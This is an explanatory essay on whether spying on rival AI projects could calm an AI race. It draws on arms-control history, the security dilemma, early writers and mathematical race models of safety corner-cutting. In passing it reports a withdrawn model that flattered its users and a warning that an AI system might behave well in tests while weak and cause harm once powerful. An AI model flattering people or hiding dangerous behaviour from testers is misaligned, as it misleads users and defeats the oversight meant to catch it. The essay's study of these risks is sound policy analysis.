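# Intelligence-gathering on rival AI projects as a stabilizer: early arms-control arguments and the evidence for them

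## What does it mean to say that spying could calm an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build very powerful artificial intelligence, usually meaning software that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. Each side has reasons to spy on the other, and AI policy researchers have mostly seen this as a danger, because it helps the side that is behind and worsens relations between the two. A less familiar argument is that if rivals race partly because they imagine the worst about each other, spying could slow both of them down by giving each better information about what the other is doing.

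Intelligence-gathering means collecting information about a rival without its consent, through spies, intercepted messages, satellites or the study of published material. A leak is information that gets out of a project without its leaders' approval and without a rival's spy taking it, such as when an engineer talks to a journalist.

### Corner-cutting and the value of a lead

The worry about racing starts from a trade-off between speed and care. Testing a system, securing it against theft and finding out why it misbehaves all take time, so a team that cuts corners by skipping this work finishes sooner. The winning team keeps most of the prize, while a disaster would harm everyone, so each team has a reason to take risks it would avoid if it were working alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race mathematically on this assumption.

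The policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks that corner-cutting has already begun. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, points out that the safety policies of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage grants that some of the speed-up could come from more practised safety teams, but then fewer known faults should have reached the public, and faults continued to do so. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users. All of this evidence concerns firms competing for customers, so it makes similar behaviour by governments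 plausible but does not establish it.

A project's lead is how far ahead of its closest rival it is, measured in time. A project with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but a three-week lead leaves little time for that work. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on competition with China from Situational Awareness, argues that each month of lead matters for safety because a tight race would push caution aside. These months could matter even more if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Progress might then become very fast, in an "intelligence explosion", and a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, as Shulman and Armstrong argued in an early paper.

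Leaks between AI projects are usually considered harmful because whatever a spy or leaker passes from the leading project to the second one shortens the lead, and with it the time the leading project might have spent on safety. The extreme case is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, since whoever copies them has the system. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying against the wartime American bomb programme, adds that discovering spies creates hostility and makes cooperation less likely. It concludes that AI espionage would probably raise the risk of catastrophe, and that people who worry about this risk might help to prevent spying even if they do not care which project wins.

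That verdict depends on the leader knowing that it has time to spare and using that time for safety, which it might not do. A reader who commented on the essay argued that, with perfect secrecy and no effective spying, a project cannot tell whether it is ahead, so it is prudent to assume that its rival has got at least as far. The project will then put as little as it can into safety, however large its lead really is.

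The essay's author replied that projects could keep their techniques secret without hiding their achievements. If everyone knew roughly how capable each project was, nobody would need a spy to measure the lead. The reader then asked how anyone would get projects to disclose their progress honestly. This is hard because a project that wants to scare off competitors will exaggerate its progress, and one that fears sabotage will play it down. It is harder for a rival to slant information it did not choose to share, although a rival that expects spies can still plant false evidence.

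### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the case for intelligence-gathering as a calming force is a chain:

1. Outsiders can observe something about a rival's project that bears on how far it has got or how carefully it is proceeding.
2. They read what they observe correctly.
3. The reading lowers their leaders' fear of the rival, or confirms that the rival is keeping an agreement.
4. The leaders then hold back. They keep their safety tests, stay inside the agreement, or drop a plan for sabotage.

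Any of these links can fail on its own. A satellite can find a data centre but not the new algorithm running inside it. Analysts can misread what they find. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are actually for a nationwide cloud computing service. Accurate intelligence can also be frightening. And leaders who are no longer afraid may keep racing for profit or prestige, or because they now think they can win.

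Even if every step in the chain held, spying would do more good than harm only if its calming effect outweighed the loss of the leader's lead. The same spy can often cause both. AI Frontiers describes the line between watching a rival's progress and stealing the secrets behind it as a fine one.

### Two states, each wrong about the other

Suppose two states, Ardenia and Belmoria, each have an AI project two years from completion, with the second year set aside for safety tests. Each government wrongly believes that the other is a year ahead and will finish, tests included, in twelve months. Either could catch up by skipping its tests. Both would prefer to keep the tests if they could be sure that the other would not finish first. Neither can be sure, so both skip them, and a year later each has built an untested system that it would have preferred to test.

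Suppose Ardenia had placed an agent inside the Belmorian project before either side dropped any tests, and the agent had reported that Belmoria was two years from finishing and still planned a year of testing. Ardenia would have learned that Belmoria was a year further from finishing than it had feared, and it could have kept its own tests.

Now suppose that the agent gets access a month later, after Belmoria has panicked, and reports that the two projects are level and that Belmoria has cancelled its tests. The first finding is good news for Ardenia, but the second offsets it, because Belmoria will now finish in a year after all. The Ardenian government had only guessed this before, and now it has a good source for it. The agent is equally honest and accurate in both versions, and the reports differ only because Belmoria has changed its plans.

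Good news that reaches only one side may also not calm the race for long. If Belmoria has no agent of its own, it will still believe that it is a year behind, and sooner or later it will drop its tests. Ardenia's next report will then be alarming. For the calm to last, each side has to see what the other is doing, or the side that has relaxed has to let the other watch it do so.

The calming effect in the example also depends on which mistake the governments start with. If each had wrongly believed it was a year ahead, accurate reports would have alarmed both and perhaps started the race. Accurate intelligence calms governments that overestimate a rival, as Americans did when they feared a Soviet "missile gap" around 1960, but it alarms governments that underestimate one. There is no general rule for predicting which mistake governments will make about AI.

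### The security dilemma

Ardenia and Belmoria were in what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, and they respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbors. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended.

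Jervis used two games to analyse the problem. In the Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter likes the shared stag best, so a hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

A nervous stag hunter who can see that the others are cooperating has no reason left to desert, but a player in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma who sees the same thing learns only that cheating would bring an especially large gain. Ardenia and Belmoria are stag hunters by assumption. Real governments, some of which may want sole control of the most powerful technology available, could be closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation is still possible there if the game is repeated indefinitely, because a player who cheats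 today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. In that case, observation helps by exposing cheats rather than by reassuring the players. Much of the disagreement over spying and AI is about which of these games the rivals are playing.

Jervis also stressed the importance of how much harm a state would suffer if it were wrong. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Supporters would therefore have needed much more reassuring evidence than opponents before agreeing to wait. In an AI race where leaders think a few months decide everything, waiting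 looks dangerous, and a mildly reassuring intelligence report may not be enough to persuade them to wait.

AI probably makes the dilemma worse, because there is less to count. Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of the same 2025 collection as Brundage's, observes that outsiders have trouble assessing AI progress because it lies in data, private code and computing clusters, whereas nuclear rivals could at least count each other's missiles. Kreps concludes that uncertainty about rivals, more than the technology's power, leads states to miscalculate, and that the uncertain years before very powerful AI arrives are therefore the most dangerous. This is close to the third link of the chain, although Kreps is mainly thinking of published test results and visible computing facilities, not spies. Kreps also argues for moving faster, which Brundage's evidence on corner-cutting gives good reason to doubt. Brundage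 adds that a frightening report could convince a government that a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and that the government may then feel it has to strike first, even on incomplete information.

### Watching, judging and three jobs for intelligence

Arms control has long distinguished monitoring from verification. Monitoring is gathering data about what a rival does, with or without its consent. In verification, political leaders use that data to judge whether the rival is keeping an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction. For example, photographing a new data centre by satellite is monitoring, while judging whether the data centre breaks a treaty limit on computing power is verification. Two governments can look at the same photograph and reach different judgements.

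*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf 2019) explains that the agreements between Washington and Moscow set up no independent body to rule on compliance. Each side watched the other with its own satellites and sensors, which the treaties call national technical means, and in later years also with inspections. Each then decided for itself what the evidence meant. Much of that evidence was ordinary intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both countries would have run these systems even without a treaty to check.

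Verifying an agreement is the first of three jobs that intelligence might do in an AI race. Tomasik (2013) argues in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* that without good verification, the other side might be arming while you are not. An agreement makes the job easier because analysts know from its text what to look for. Nobody expects certainty, and the American standard in the 1970s was to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the danger.

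Reassurance is a separate task that arises when rivals have no agreement, and it is what Ardenia's agent was doing. Instead of checking whether the rival has exceeded an agreed limit, analysts have to answer the much broader question of how far it has progressed and what it intends to do next. They also lack the help a treaty can provide. The 1972 arms agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding forces in ways that would impede verification, but a state that has made no such promises is free to hide its work.

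The third job is to deter cheating, which requires restraint from the side being watched. A government thinking of breaking an agreement weighs what it would gain against the chance of discovery. The Congressional Research Service notes that close monitoring also makes cheating harder, because a cheat may have to build new facilities or alter old ones to stay hidden, and may end up with less confidence in the weapons it produces there. Deterrence works only if the would-be cheat believes that someone is watching. An agent whom nobody suspects can reassure the government that receives the reports but deters no one, and intelligence agencies dislike revealing what they can see.

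Deterring cheating also requires a response that the cheat would want to avoid. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts thought the United States would do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. Some therefore opposed the treaties no matter how good the monitoring was.

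## What did analysts before 2022 say about watching rival AI projects?

Most early writers on AI races wanted someone to watch AI projects. They wrote about treaty inspectors, police surveillance and scientists who follow each other's work, but few had spies in mind. They hoped that watching would let states make and keep agreements. Their work contains mainly parts of the argument that a spy's report could calm a government even when there is no agreement to verify. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, described how fear of a rival's secret work could drive an arms race, and Tomasik explained why governments that can see they have time might not panic. Neither recommended spying as the remedy, and Gubrud thought that some kinds of spying would be hard to tell from an attack.

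### Shulman's starting point

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed a dispute over whether governments could slow AI down. Several writers wanted regulation to delay progress so that developers would have more time to make intelligent machines safe. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's abstract promises an explanation of how AI differs from nuclear weapons but does not mention spying, leaks or monitoring, so the abstract alone is no evidence that Shulman thought spying could stabilize an AI race.

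If competition keeps countries from slowing down, a country that could see its rivals slowing down would have less to lose by doing the same. But the commentators whom Shulman discusses also expected an intelligence explosion to move too fast for people to deliberate over it at length or supervise it. An intelligence service needs time to collect a report, check it and persuade officials to believe it, so if events moved that quickly, any reassurance would have to arrive before the explosion began.

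Tomasik cites the paper, which he credits to Shulman and Armstrong jointly, for the point that private developers might keep control of advanced AI if they could hide from governments, but that better surveillance makes hiding harder. This point is mainly about governments finding private companies. Tomasik expects the American military to take over the leading private project at some point, unless the military is already secretly ahead. A takeover would hardly reassure foreign governments, because a company they had thought of as a business would have become part of a rival's armed forces.

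### Could anyone check an AI treaty?

Two years after Shulman's paper, Shulman and Armstrong argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. A state can usually tolerate a new nuclear power, since deterrence has held and the existing powers protect their allies. Advanced AI endangers everyone as soon as somebody builds it, because it could cause a catastrophic accident or let its owner dominate all other states. An agreement to develop it more carefully would therefore be very valuable.

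Checking the agreement would be much harder, though. A bomb programme needs rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, which outsiders can look for, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong thought verification would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every country that signed. They suggested states might accept this because the stakes were so high, but did not explain how the monitoring would work.

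They also hoped that AI itself would help. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules and take the next steps slowly. But the winners would be policing the losers only after the race was over, and the prospect of losing is one reason states race.

Shulman and Armstrong discuss spies only as a means of stealing technology. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with a great deal of help from agents inside the American programme. Britain, which had taken part in that programme openly, followed in 1952, and the next two countries tested only in 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong took these gaps to suggest that a leading state might be the only one with advanced AI for months or years. They did not conclude that spying could be reassuring, although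 one could argue from the Soviet case that a state has less reason to fear coming second if it trusts its spies to bring home any breakthrough. That argument fits badly with their belief that a rival a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind.

The nuclear record also left them unsure whether leaders who understood a technology's danger would hold back from it. Scientists on the American bomb project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. No leader had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of extinction to get a decisive weapon, so the episode reveals little about what a government would do if it faced that choice over AI.

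Even a perfect view of a rival's safety work might not show whether its AI system was safe. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a system could behave well in tests while it was weak and cause great harm once it became powerful. An intelligence agent could therefore report accurately that a rival's system had passed every test even though it was still dangerous.

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, was more pessimistic about treaties and called verifying a worldwide ban on AI research "a nonstarter". Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it was to talk states out of nuclear weapons, and international institutions could not verify a ban on those weapons either. A ban on AI research would be harder still, because there were many possible routes to AI and the research cost so little that people could do it in a garage.

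The garage argument is much weaker now that the leading AI projects depend on huge data centres, but another of McGinnis's arguments has held up better. Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed that scientists swear not to do research that could lead to AI capable of displacing the human race. McGinnis objected that even scientists who wanted to keep this oath would struggle to do so, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will matter in the long run. A foreign analyst would have the same trouble, because if the people who make a discovery cannot tell how much closer it brings them to very powerful AI, an analyst reading their stolen notes will not know whether to be alarmed.

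McGinnis concluded that the American government should pay for research into AI that would not harm people, with panels of experts choosing the projects, as they do for medical research. If these systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help guard against more dangerous ones. A country confident of staying ahead has less need to know what its rivals are doing. But the rivals would have to trust an American lead, which McGinnis thought reasonable because the United States gains more than other countries from world peace. A government that disagreed would see the same policy as a reason to race, as in the security dilemma.

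McGinnis did believe that better information calms people. He argued that AI that could analyse the effects of new technologies would reduce the fears they often provoke, and so prevent needless regulation. But he applied this only to democratic decisions about technology, not to rival states' fears of each other.

### When watching looks like attacking

Gubrud had come to the subject earlier, through nanotechnology. The 1997 paper is largely about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. They might double in number in as little as fifteen minutes, and AI could run the whole process. A state that started one doubling late would face a rival with roughly twice its forces, and an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

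Gubrud thought that under those conditions it might be impossible to keep an armed peace at low levels of armament without strict arms control and "highly intrusive verification provisions". In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Gubrud adds that states would have to give up some sovereignty to allow this. Nobody has built an assembler, but similar reasoning applies to AI systems that speed up AI research, because a small delay could also grow into a large disadvantage there.

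Gubrud saw that secrecy feeds a race, because fear of what a competitor may be doing in secret, worst-case analysis and unfamiliar technology could together overwhelm diplomats and even intelligence analysts. That supports the idea that states may race because of false fears. But Gubrud's scenarios suggest that better intelligence would not remove those fears.

States have traditionally tolerated peacetime spying, or at least not treated it as grounds for a nuclear strike. Gubrud imagined devices as small as insects that could spy on weapons and disable them. A state that found such devices on its territory could not tell whether its rival was collecting information or preparing to disarm it, and it might get no further warning before an attack. The same worry applies to hacking, since an intruder who can read the files on an AI project's network may also be able to steal or destroy them.

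Accurate intelligence about a rival can also provoke an attack that it was meant to help prevent. Gubrud describes a weaker state that starts secretly building up its forces to gain an early lead. Once its enemies find out, the state may feel that it has to attack before it loses that lead.

Some secrets help to keep the peace. Cold War strategists thought missile submarines were profoundly stabilising because they could hide in the ocean, survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make hiding impossible. Each side would then know more about the other and have more reason to fear a first strike. AI projects have no exact equivalent of the submarine, but a government that watches a rival's project closely may learn its vulnerabilities as well as its purpose.

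### Seeing that there is still time

The nearest thing to a calming argument in these early texts is Tomasik's reply to a friend who worried that publicly discussing an AI arms race might prompt governments to start one sooner. Tomasik quotes an anecdote from the philosopher David Chalmers that gives the worry some support. When Chalmers discussed the dangers of advanced AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

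Tomasik nevertheless leaned towards talking openly. He thought that governments that considered the problem decades in advance would see that negotiations had time to work before they fell far behind, so they would be less likely to panic and build up their own defences. Most AI research also seemed to be public, so a country lost little by waiting. This is very close to the calming argument, except that the information comes from open publication rather than espionage.

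Tomasik's argument, written in 2013 and last revised in 2016, also reflects a time when very powerful AI looked far away to most people and leading laboratories published much of their work. A government that sees very powerful AI as close will draw a different lesson from the same openness. And when projects stop publishing, governments lose the easy access to information that Tomasik relied on. Spying could recover some of that information, although Tomasik did not make that argument.

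Tomasik was less hopeful about whether agreements would restrain anyone. Ted Greenwood, whose work on arms control Tomasik quotes, concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. He found that agreements might have held back Soviet programmes in one area, by limiting the number of separately aimed warheads on existing missiles. In 1990 he gave more credit to the treaty that had banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but it too stopped only a particular use of known technology. If Greenwood was right, the record of arms control is little evidence of whether monitoring could support an AI agreement, which might have to delay a technology that does not exist yet.

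The effects of spying and leaks also depend on what information reaches the rival. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that competing teams would be less safe because they could not share ideas about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share ideas about making AI more capable either, which would slow them down, so the net effect was unclear. The effect of a leak is uncertain for the same reason, since it might help a rival build its system sooner or more safely.

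Bostrom later thought, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer and leave less room for precautions that take time. The possible risk from openness about capabilities is a problem for anyone who hopes that spying will calm a race, because Ardenia's agent calmed its government with news about capabilities.

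Geist (2016) wanted AI researchers to help monitor developments in AI weapons and set up "Track II" diplomacy, in which experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments. Geist hoped this would make later arms-control agreements possible. Researchers are better placed than most spies to understand AI work, but their governments may restrict what they see. Geist also pointed out that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve weapons that select and attack their own targets, so observers who looked only for autonomous weapons would miss them.

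### Dafoe's conditions for an agreement

Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, gathered many of these problems into a research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). He wrote much of it as a list of questions and thanked Shulman, among many others, for contributing ideas. In the introduction, Dafoe asks what people will need to know and arrange to "reassure groups so that they do not act out of fear", which is close to the aim of the calming argument. He does not propose spying as a way to do this.

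Dafoe suggests that states are more likely to cooperate over very powerful AI under six conditions:

1. Both sides see that they have a lot to gain from an agreement, or a lot to lose without one.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree about what keeping the agreement would involve.
4. Others can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
5. A state that keeps its word does not risk much if the other side cheats.
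6. Neither side has much other reason to cheat.

The risk from cheating depends partly on how quickly a party could achieve breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement and gaining a decisive advantage before others respond. If that would take years, the honest side has time to catch up.

Dafoe thought that AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four conditions, but might do better on the first if governments came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's existence. In 2018, Dafoe also thought that China and the West had a fairly cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races, though relations have worsened since. Dafoe added that new technical methods might make compliance easier to check and cheating less dangerous.

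Intelligence-gathering could help in both respects. A spy who gives early warning of cheating gives the honest side more time to respond, so the cheat gains less. But spies can rarely make compliance *publicly* verifiable. A government with a secret source inside its rival's project often cannot show anyone the evidence without exposing the source, whether the evidence shows compliance or cheating. Intelligence-gathering also cannot help two governments that disagree about what they promised.

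One way to make the evidence public is to have a third party do the watching. Dafoe describes four possible institutions, each stronger than the last. An international safety agency would set standards so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. Dafoe considers this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violators. A third kind of institution could enforce the rules itself. The most powerful would hold a monopoly on developing and controlling the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

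An inspector who reports to everyone avoids the weakness of Ardenia's lone agent, whose good news reassured only one government. But great powers would have to let the inspector in, and the stronger institutions would require them to give up a good deal of power. Dafoe asks what could persuade them to do that, and how to build a world institution that would not itself become totalitarian.

Dafoe expected AI surveillance to shift power first towards governments, particularly authoritarian ones, but suggested that it could also make agreements about AI verifiable. This is the agenda's most direct claim that more monitoring could make the world safer, although Dafoe made it only in passing and tied it to agreements. Dafoe also mentioned encryption methods that let investigators search data for evidence of a crime without seeing the data, which might reduce the conflict between security and privacy.

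Lie detection is another possibility, for which Dafoe thanks Shulman. Dafoe was writing about domestic politics, where a reliable, trusted lie detector could make politicians more sincere or lead them to deceive themselves. Between rival states, it could help get AI projects to disclose their progress honestly, but an official who sincerely believed a false account of a project would still pass the test.

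Some of the best evidence against the calming argument comes from the agenda's discussion of public opinion. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew how far the Soviet programme had got. President Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that Sputnik was not a significant development. But the public was alarmed, and policy followed public opinion. Within months the launch had changed American technology policy, and the government had set up the military research agency now called DARPA. One episode cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a reassuring report may not be enough if only officials see it or believe it.

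### Companies that open themselves to checks

Between 2019 and 2021 several researchers turned to competition between AI companies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated corner-cutting by companies as a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if each has reason to trust that the others will too. As in a stag hunt, each company needs some evidence that the others will cooperate.

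In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues looked for ways to supply such evidence. They drew on arms control research, citing surveys of how states verify treaties and Jervis's work on the security dilemma. They mainly proposed that AI developers make claims about their work that outsiders can check, using tools such as independent audits and precise measurements of computing power.

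Checks of this kind make it harder for a project to exaggerate or understate its progress, and they don't require espionage. But they depend on the developer wanting others to believe its claims. A government project that hoped to win by surprise would have no reason to invite auditors, so its rivals would have to rely on intelligence-gathering.

Governments also need people who can make sense of what they find. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. This was meant to help governments steer AI and notice threats early, including AI systems with important new strategic capabilities. A government that tests AI systems itself should also be less likely to misread a report about a foreign one, though Whittlestone and Clark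 were not trying to calm an arms race.

### Where the early writers disagreed

Most of the writers who compared AI with nuclear weapons thought AI would be harder to check. McGinnis was considering a worldwide ban on research, which would fail if a single hidden group evaded it. Shulman and Armstrong wanted to monitor whole countries for much the same reason. A government that only wants to know whether its main rival is about to win has far less to watch, perhaps a handful of large projects whose locations it already knows. These writers' pessimism about treaties is therefore a weaker argument against spying as reassurance, unless a small, cheap project could overtake the large ones.

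They also differed over secrecy. Dafoe suggested that if close races are more dangerous, leading projects should stop their capabilities from spreading. Tomasik's scenario, in which governments don't panic, relies on research that everyone can read. Both aims could be met if rivals could learn how far a project had got without learning how it got there. Much of the case for intelligence-gathering depends on whether that is possible.

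Dafoe was not sure that close races are always more dangerous, and cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. Dafoe also asked how confident a leading team could be about its rivals' performance and its own ability to keep a known lead. The argument that intelligence-gathering calms a race assumes that more confidence would make the team more careful. A 2013 mathematical model that Shulman himself built with Armstrong and Bostrom had already given reason to doubt this, because teams in the model can take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress.

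## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors can finish sooner by taking risks. In these models, learning about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. A team that learns its rival is far behind can take fewer risks, but one that learns its rival is close has a reason to take more. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much a small advantage matters and whether the teams can still react to each other.

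### The 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' projects pose no danger.

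A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, most differences in ability are too large for a weaker team to make up by dropping precautions. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a strong, careful one by dropping enough of them.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium at each of three levels of knowledge. In an equilibrium, no team could gain by changing only its own safety level.

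With no information, teams do not even know their own capability. They all face the same decision, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains esε/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

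s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. More capable teams choose more safety because they will probably win anyway. Take two teams. A team of capability x is ahead of its rival with probability x/µ, so a cut of ε costs it εx/µ. The cut also takes it past any rival that was just in front. Since abler rivals spend part of their advantage on safety, scores bunch together, and the team's chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − s′)µ), where s′ is the rate at which safety increases with capability. Winning is again worth es more than losing, so gain and cost are equal when es = x(1 − s′). The solution is:

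s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1

With n teams, the divisor becomes en − e + 1.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to go down to s − Δ to draw level. It would then win an AI that works with probability s − Δ, whereas by staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that:

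s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent when the leader's gap is 0.8 and 90 per cent when it is 0.1. A close race is dangerous here because both teams know that it is close.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
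|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the first row, for example, the more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2/3. Under private information, it turns half of that into safety, or 1/3, which leaves a risk of 2/3. Under public information, its safety equals its lead over the other team, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3.

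Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is a hazard, and that everyone is safest when no team knows anything. But their "no information" case is a poor guide to the effects of spying, because it requires teams to be ignorant of their own capability, and spying on a rival does not change how well a team knows itself. They thought teams were close to this kind of ignorance in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Spying is better judged by comparing private information, where each team knows only its own capability, with public information, where teams also know their rivals' capabilities, and the results of that comparison are mixed.

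At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer than private, and is more dangerous once µ is above 1. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67. Less hostile rivals therefore have more to gain from knowing about each other, at least when taking more risks can offset much of a gap in ability.

When ability matters a great deal, the risk is small either way but much higher under public information. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, it is about 1 per cent under private information and 10 per cent under public information. Under private information only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is rare. Under public information two strong teams will also take large risks if their abilities are close.

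### A spy whom the rival does not suspect

Secret spying fits neither the private nor the public case. Under public information, each team knows its rival's capability and knows that the rival has the same information about it. A government with an undiscovered agent inside a rival project knows that project's capability, but the rival acts as if it were unobserved.

The rules in Armstrong and colleagues' model also cover this case, which they did not work out. In the first row of the table, there are two teams, and enmity and µ both equal 1. The team without a spy has capability y. It does not suspect that it is being spied on and sets its safety at y/2, which gives it a score of y/2. The team with the spy has capability x and knows the score it has to beat. If x is more than y/2, it can win by setting its safety just below x − y/2.

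The average risk of disaster then falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63. If the spying team is the more capable one, the risk falls to 0.50, because the team sees how large its lead is and uses what it can spare to be safer. If it is the less capable one, the risk rises to 0.75, because it learns exactly how much safety it must give up to win. The spying team wins three races out of four instead of half of them. In the second row of the table, where µ is 2, the two effects on risk cancel out and the average stays at 0.33.

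In this model, a spy makes the race safer by reporting to the leading project and more dangerous by reporting to the one behind, even if the spy steals no technology. The calculation also assumes that the other team never suspects a spy. A team that suspects one can no longer expect its rival to be guessing, and may cut its own safety in response. But a team that knows it is being watched can sometimes benefit, because it can commit to a course of action and rely on its rival to find out.

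The 2013 model is a poor guide to how spying might support an agreement, because it contains no agreements. Each team makes one choice, and nobody can slow down after seeing a rival slow down. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that better coordination might let teams escape the equilibrium altogether. They also noted that the secrecy their results seem to favour can make it harder to build the trust that agreements would need.

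### How much does a small lead matter?

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. This gives closely matched teams an extreme incentive to cut safety, because a tiny cut can turn certain defeat into certain victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post, attributes the race to the bottom in such models to this sudden jump from defeat to victory. It adds that uncertainty about a rival's capability partly smooths the jump, which helps explain why ignorance looks so safe in the model. In a real race, luck also affects who wins, even if the teams know everything about each other.

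Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model. A higher score now only improves a state's chance of winning. The size of the improvement depends on decisiveness, which they call m. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

If m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

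When decisiveness is very low, every state chooses full safety, since cutting corners gains it almost nothing. Risk then generally increases with decisiveness. At intermediate levels, knowing a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader feels secure and the laggard sees little point in taking risks, while states that discover they are close give up most of their precautions.

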